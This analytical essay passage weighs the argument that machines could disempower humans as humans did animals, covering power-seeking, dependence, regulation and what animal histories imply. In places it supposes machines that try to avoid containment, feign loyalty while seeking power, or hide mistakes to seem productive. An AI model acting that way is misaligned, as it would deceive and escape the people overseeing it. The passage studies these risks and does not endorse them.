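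Carlsmith also explains why mistakes with AI might be harder to correct than mistakes with other technologies. A machine with goals and a good understanding of the world might try to spread and to avoid the people containing it, while leaked nuclear waste, though dangerous, tries to do neither. Such a machine would also differ from nearly every species that people have failed to control. Rats learn to avoid traps and bacteria become resistant to drugs, but neither can plan against the people trying to get rid of them.

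### Machines depend on human industry

Machines need electricity, chips, cooling and repairs, and people run most of the power stations, factories and mines that provide them. If enough people stopped supplying data centres, the machines in them would stop running. Early humans did not depend on gorillas for anything comparable.

Being depended on gives a group power only if it can withhold what it provides. Humans depend on soil microbes but don't have to bargain with them, because microbes cannot deliberately stop working. People can, but an intelligent opponent might prepare for it. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees had never flicked the off switch to humanity. He answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine could do this much better.

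A country that relied on machines to run its hospitals, food supply and defence might also be unable to switch them off without killing many of its own people, just as early farming villages could not give up their grain. This could happen without the machines planning it. The machines would depend less on people if robots did more of the work in mines and power stations. Their dependence on human industry is therefore a strong objection to the claim that machines could gain power over humans soon, but a weaker objection to the claim that they ever could.

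### People can study and regulate machines

People can test an AI system, limit what it can access, and pass laws about who may build one, whereas no chimpanzee could have studied early humans and warned the others. A participant in the forum discussion points out that researchers can put the same machine in many different situations and see what it does, which is much harder with a person. Vinding's claim that people could understand machines in general terms also supports this contrast.

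But people also understand polio very well, and it still spreads, partly because governments do not always cooperate. Regulating AI could fail in the same way. One careful company cannot make the others careful, and a country that slows down may worry that its rivals won't. Some people might want powerful machines to gain power over other people, a possibility Bales mentions but sets aside. Humans have a much better chance than the apes had because they can study and regulate machines, but that does not ensure that enough people will do so.

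### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, and reject the comparison with a second species. They compare AI to electricity and the internet instead. They expect its effects to be very large but to take decades, because companies must turn new methods into useful products, and workers and institutions must then learn to use them.

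Their main objection is that capability and power are different. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, describes them as contrasting two accounts of how people might lose control. In one, making a system more capable more or less automatically makes it more powerful. In the other, a system's power depends on how people deploy and restrict it. For example, a system might judge loan applications better than any banker, but it can't decide who gets a loan until a bank lets it approve them.

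In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems. A system cannot remove these limits by improving its own design. They also hold that people can control machines without *alignment* (giving a machine goals that match human ones), and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A bank can similarly guard against theft by limiting what each employee can do, without making every employee honest.

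Narayanan and Kapoor also question how often machines will be far better than people at things that matter. In chess, a computer can use its speed to examine millions of positions. They think forecasting events such as elections is different, because much of what happens is unpredictable even with more computation. They predict that trained teams of people with simple tools will stay about as good as AI at such forecasts. The writer Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be surprising if humans had reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes largely from tools and training, and that better AI will improve it too.

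The distinction between capability and power fits the history of humans and other species, since people gained most of their present power long after they had modern brains. But this history also shows that capability can help a species acquire the other things it needs for power, as when humans learned to mine coal.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reply that people will hand power to machines. In a public debate with Kapoor that dkalish describes, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that human supervision would be brief because machines would become better than people at checking other machines. Lifland and colleagues also expect the profit motive and competition between the United States and China to remove many of the obstacles to AI adoption. Bales similarly argues that because AI already trades stocks and operates military drones, machines might have a great deal of power before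 they ever tried to take more.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is like earlier technologies, since a change that starts gradually can speed up later. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with electricity, because electricity does not make plans, but it does much less to weaken the distinction itself. If people have to hand over power before machines can have it, then machine power depends partly on a long series of human decisions. Human power over gorillas did not depend on gorillas' decisions in this way. Whether people would make those decisions well is a separate question, and the claim that control is not particularly hard has not yet been tested on machines more capable than the people supervising them.

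### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has argued that the main fallacy in the debate is equating intelligence with dominance. He notes that the smartest people do not usually rule, and that many have no wish to. On this view, some people want to dominate because humans evolved as a hierarchical social species. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a similar drive, while orangutans, which are intelligent but not very social, do not. LeCun expects engineers to build machines like a politician's brilliant staff, who are often smarter than the politician but have no desire to replace them.

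LeCun is probably right that a machine would not want power for the reasons a baboon does, but a machine with no drive to dominate might still seek power because it is useful for some other goal, a possibility that Carlsmith and Bales both discuss. A system pursuing almost any goal would have some reason to acquire money, for example, and more money usually helps more. This reasoning applies only to machines that pursue goals of their own over long periods. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, partly because people will probably act to prevent it.

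The comparison with a politician's staff also assumes what LeCun needs to show, that engineers will be able to build machines that stay loyal. A staff member who wanted more power would often find it useful to seem loyal. Human staff have further reasons to behave, since their boss can dismiss them and they need other people's help to do almost anything. Whether people would keep similar advantages over machines depends on the practical limits that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

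Another reply to LeCun is that machines could be decisive for humans without any desire to rule them, just as most of the species that people have driven extinct died out as a side effect of hunting, farming or trade. His claim therefore counts against the fear that machines would set out to control people, but hardly at all against the possibility that human lives would come to depend on what machines did for other reasons.

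### The argument that remains

A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. Humans are decisive for many large animals, often unintentionally. The human mind helped make this possible, but only together with culture, energy, large numbers and organisation. Machines might become better than people at much of the learning, inventing and organising that this power requires. If people also let machines run so much of the economy, armed forces and government that people could neither stop the machines nor manage without them, human fate would depend largely on what the machines did.

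This argument is much weaker than the original because greater intelligence is no longer enough. The machines also need access to energy, industry and institutions, and for now people control that access. The conclusion is about dependence and does not imply that machines would get whatever they wanted from people, just as people do not get whatever they want from rats. The animal case also can't tell us how likely any of this is. It shows that one kind of creature can come to determine the fate of others that are stronger, older or more numerous, which is useful mainly against the claim that this could never happen to humans.

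Machines could also gain power without humans losing much of theirs. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. In *domination*, machines have illegitimate power over what people do. In *incapacitation*, people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or build a good life. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity has no influence over how civilisation develops. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach to show that power need not take anything from the people subject to it, since the coach directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. Machines that grew rich by inventing medicines might likewise leave people healthier and still in charge of their own governments. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require machines to have extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

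Estimating the probability that machines will disempower humanity requires evidence about the machines themselves. Carlsmith made one of the more careful attempts, using six premises about what people will be able to build, why they would deploy it, and whether it would seek power. None of the premises is about gorillas or any other animal. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5 percent that machines would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. Carlsmith describes that estimate as subjective and highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later.

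## How humans treat animals in their power, and what would carry over to machines

Writers often pick one animal as a guide to how machines would use the kind of power over people that people have over many animals. Pessimists tend to pick ants under a building site, while optimists prefer dogs or bees. Both can find an example because people treat different animals so differently, as the following five cases show.

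| Animals | Usefulness to people | Competition for space or food | Cost of removing them | Moral concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed chickens | High | Low | Low | Some, with limited effect | Vast numbers, short and often painful lives |
| Working horses | High until engines replaced them | Moderate, since they ate the crops of much farmland | Low | Some | A steep fall, then a partial recovery |
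| Mountain gorillas | Some, through tourism | High | Low | High | A slow recovery under guard |
| Rats in cities | Almost none | High | High | Very little | They thrive although people keep killing them |
| Ants on building sites | None that builders notice | Only on the site | Almost none | Almost none | Colonies die, but most species are unaffected |

### Chickens and horses

People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year. Because chickens are useful, the species is in no danger, but that does little for the individual bird. Farmers feed and shelter chickens because they lose money on birds that die early, but they have little reason to give a bird more space if it costs more than it earns. Even this limited protection doesn't extend to most male chicks of egg-laying breeds, which can't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Hatcheries kill billions of them each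 year, usually within a day of hatching. Moral concern has changed some of this. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens in 2012, and Germany banned the routine killing of male chicks in 2022.

Horses show what can happen when an animal stops being useful. Csorba (1959) traced their decline in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, written for the US Department of Agriculture.

| Year | Number in the United States | What the count covers |
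|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | Horses and mules on farms |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | Horses and mules on farms |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | Horses and mules on farms |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | Horses and mules on farms |
| 2023 | 6.65 million | All horses, on and off farms |

The last figure comes from the American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact of the Horse Industry in the USA*. Because it includes horses that the earlier counts left out, the recovery since 1958 is smaller than it looks. A census table, *Horses and Mules*, gives a slightly lower low point of just under 3 million on farms in 1959.

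Earlier machines had not reduced the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railways ruined the coach trade between Liverpool and Manchester, where the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one in about three years. But the trains brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Tractors and lorries, however, eventually did almost everything a working horse could do. Csorba cites a study from the American South in which tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half compared with mules.

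The number of horses and mules fell by about 3 percent a year between 1920 and 1940. Most of this decline probably happened because farmers bred fewer foals, since it was slow enough for old age to account for much of it. Only 6 percent of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* cites economic historians who found that many farmers kept their old horses after buying a machine, partly out of attachment. But the decline sped up to about 10 percent a year in the 1950s, and by 1956 nearly half of the animals leaving farms became pet food.

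Most horses today do work that an engine can't take over, because their owners want a horse. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) estimates that about 3 percent of the horses in Maryland households do traditional work, while most of the others are for riding, racing or competitions. This demand is unreliable. Across the main American breeds, owners registered 55 percent fewer foals in 2022 than in 2001.

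Machines could not replace people in quite the same way they replaced horses. Owners decided whether horses had foals, so they could reduce the number of horses without killing any. People who lost their jobs to machines could still have children if they had another way to get food and shelter. Many people also own property or can vote. These advantages would help only as long as the machines, or the people running them, respected property rights and elections.

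### Gorillas, rats and ants

Moral concern did the most for mountain gorillas, whose recovery depended on rangers and vets. Tourism makes it hard to separate concern from usefulness. Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with the gorillas, and they pay it largely because they care about the animals. Concern was not enough by itself. Grauer's gorillas, close relatives in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, declined by well over half in the two decades after 1995, as war brought armed groups and miners who hunted them for food. People abroad presumably cared about both kinds, but paying for guards and keeping order were much harder in a war zone.

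Rats get almost none of this goodwill. They live in cities because killing all of them would cost more than people are willing to pay, if it is possible at all. The Canadian province of Alberta has stayed almost free of rats since the 1950s, but it began inspecting farms along its eastern border when the first rats were just arriving. Some owners take pet rats to the vet, while the main US animal welfare law excludes rats of the same species bred for research. The animal's nature therefore can't be the only thing that determines how people treat it.

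Builders usually kill ants without thinking about them. The world's land has an average of about 150 ants per square metre, so a 500-square-metre building plot would have about 75,000. No one wants those ants dead, but moving them would delay the work. Carlsmith's *Killing the ants* places such deaths among the many harms people do because they are "prioritizing something else". German law, however, protects the wood ants that build large mounds in forests, and volunteers move their nests out of the way of construction.

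### Harm through indifference

Those who fear that machines could destroy people without hating them usually compare the danger to how humans treat ants. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, concluded that the risks of AI come from indifference rather than malice, and that nearly all serious writers reject the robot uprising of films. If a machine's goal requires land, energy or materials that people are using, and the machine gives human welfare no weight, it has no reason to leave those things alone unless taking them would hinder its goal more than help it.

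Most of the extinctions that people have caused were side effects, which gives this argument considerable support. But the ant example is selective, because it starts with a building site. People are just as indifferent to most worms on the deep-sea floor, and the worms are mostly fine because people want little from their habitat. Indifference is dangerous when the powerful side needs the same things as the weaker one. People live almost everywhere and use a large share of the best land, so a rapidly growing machine economy would have difficulty avoiding them, though a small one might never need to displace anyone.

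Building work also rarely wipes out a whole species of ant. For the comparison to imply human extinction, machines would have to build over nearly all the places where people live, or change the air or climate until people could not survive. People would also resist, which would make them hard to remove and give them some of the protection that rats have.

Machines that cared only slightly about people might still spare them if doing so took few resources. A reply in the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that very intelligent machines might care about people slightly. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that could collect the rest would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone.

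Human behaviour gives this idea mixed support. There are only about a thousand mountain gorillas, and people have mostly been willing to leave them a few hundred square kilometres of forest. But people have also let animals die out when saving them would have cost very little, because their concern was too weak to make them act in time. Australia had a recovery plan for the Bramble Cay melomys years before the rodent was declared extinct, and a small captive colony might have saved it, but the rescue attempt came too late.

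### Whether people could trade with machines

A more hopeful model is mutual benefit, in which machines treat people well because they gain from it. A common reply is that people don't trade with ants. The researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that this reply rests on a misunderstanding of why they don't. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as clearing dirt out of pipes, finding leaks inside walls or staying out of kitchens, and people cannot get most of these services by force.

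Grace roughly estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and Grace raises the wage to $5 a day to tempt them away from foraging. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram animal carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs Grace expects on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. Grace's figures do not fit together well, because a million ants would normally gather far more than 70 grams a day. But a colony that moved only that much would probably be smaller and even cheaper to feed, so the error does not weaken Grace's argument.

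In Grace's view, trade with ants fails because people can't tell them what they want or what they would give in return. An ant may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. People and machines can already talk to each other, so they would not face this barrier. Even a crude bargain, such as leaving a building in return for safety, would save both sides trouble. But Grace concedes that machines may eventually be able to do everything people can, whereas people can't do everything ants can.

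One objection is that being able to communicate has not made other animals trading partners. Horses understood commands and worked for food, but their owners decided how much they worked, what they ate and when they were sold. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that trade reliably benefits both sides only if each can refuse it. In the economist David Ricardo's example, England and Portugal can both make cloth and wine, and they produce more in total if each specialises in one. If England conquered Portugal, specialising would still increase production, but England would decide how to divide the cloth and wine, and Portugal might end up with less than before.

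*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that trade gives the weaker side no extra security unless something already stops the stronger side from taking what it wants. People can talk to machines, but they would also need to be able to refuse them for trade to make people more secure.

Another objection is that people might not earn enough to live on, even if machines respected their right to refuse. Economists often reply that everyone has a *comparative advantage*, a task at which they are least bad compared with others. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to show why this did not save horses. In one day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time each takes to plough an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so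 the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

Suppose a farmer has a tractor, a horse and 3 acres to plough. The tractor alone can plough them in three-fifths of the day, which leaves time for 20 ton-miles of hauling. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time for 30 ton-miles, so the horse adds 10. At 5 cents a ton-mile, that earns the farmer 50 cents a day. If the horse's food and care cost 60 cents a day, the farmer is better off without it. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, it does not guarantee that the pay will cover a worker's needs.

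The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but farmers still got rid of their horses, perhaps because stables, vets and the farmer's own time had not become cheaper. Machines might lower people's cost of living much more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse, so cheaper goods might make up for lower pay. But machines might also lower the value of human work faster than they lower the cost of living.

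Bees and wolves are better examples of mutual benefit than ants, but they are favourable choices too. Beekeepers house their bees and treat them for parasites, but take much of their honey and often give them sugar syrup instead. They have good reason to keep the bees alive because nobody has an affordable machine that makes honey or pollinates an orchard as well as bees do. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and usually leave the young monkeys alone. In 2015 Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported that the wolves caught rodents in 67 percent of attempts among the monkeys and 25 percent elsewhere. Neither animal owns the other, so this is closer to what Grace has in mind, but it works partly because the wolves have no substitute for the monkeys.

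Grace's point about communication still matters while people have something to offer or can do serious damage. Talking makes it easier to avoid destructive fights like those in the Hawk–Dove game. Promising to move out of the way requires no special skill, so people could do it even after machines surpassed them at every kind of work, though they would need somewhere else to go.

### Machines as the domesticated side

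Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares machines, rather than humans, to the animals. Like LeCun, it traces the wish to dominate to evolution. Dogs have mostly lost their wild ancestors' aggression towards people because breeders didn't let dogs that bit have puppies. People likewise choose which AI systems to develop and release, and customers want systems that are safe and friendly. By this reasoning, machines should resemble dogs more than rivals. The essay's ideal is a machine as willing to be switched off as the cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* is to be eaten. The cow recommends parts of its own body to diners.

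Human Progress also presents an opposing view from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition among companies and among armed forces already works like natural selection and will favour selfish machines. The essay replies that people are still making the choices. Both could be true. If customers choose whichever system finishes the most work, and hiding mistakes helps a system finish more, customers could favour dishonesty without wanting it.

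The dog is also about the most favorable example for the essay's argument. By the essay's own account, breeders made some dogs aggressive on purpose, most cats choose their own mates, and cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. The Soviet fox experiment produced an aggressive line as well as a tame one. An army may likewise select for traits very different from those a family wants in a pet.

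A larger problem with the comparison is that dogs never became more powerful than their breeders. An owner can still have a dangerous dog put down, so breeders can correct their mistakes in every generation. People might be unable to correct machines that had gained power over them. Domestication can therefore suggest what motives machines would have when they gained power, but it gives no reason to expect those motives to stay the same afterwards. The comparison also weakens if companies let AI systems design and select their successors, since people would then do less of the breeding.

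### Motives that machines need not share

People treat animals as they do partly because of evolved motives. They raise chickens because they get hungry and like meat. The American Horse Council Foundation attributes the survival of the horse industry partly to the way horses "tug at the human heart". Owning a fast racehorse can also bring status. Thoroughbred breeders registered about 2,000 foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s, while farm horses were disappearing. Rats disgust many people, and gorillas probably get extra sympathy because their faces and families resemble human ones.

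A machine would not have any of these motives just because it was intelligent. Eden rejects the idea that human traits would appear in machines on their own. This removes some reasons for fear, since a machine that never gets hungry has no reason to raise people for meat, and some reasons for hope, since it might feel nothing like the affection that makes people keep horses they don't need. Machines could still acquire something like that affection from the human writing they learn from, or because developers train them to be kind. How well that would work depends on training methods and can't be inferred from the history of chickens and horses.

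Usefulness, competition and the difficulty of removal are more likely to carry over to machines, because they matter to almost anyone pursuing a goal with limited resources. If people had considered only these three things, rats would probably live much as they do now, horses would have had little chance of recovery after tractors arrived, and mountain gorillas might well be extinct. People in the gorillas' position would therefore have good reason to want machines with some concern for them. A machine with strong and consistent concern might treat people better than people treat gorillas, because it would have no appetite or vanity competing with that concern.

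The five cases show that a powerful species can treat weaker ones in very different ways, but they don't show how likely each outcome is for people. If each case counts equally, people have deliberately protected one in five of the animals in the wild. If each individual animal counts equally, ants make up more than 99.999 percent of the total, and most of them never encounter a builder. Neither figure is a probability, because the cases are examples of different outcomes rather than a random sample. Adding more animals would not solve the problem, because humans would still be the powerful species in every case, and machines may treat people differently from how humans treat animals.
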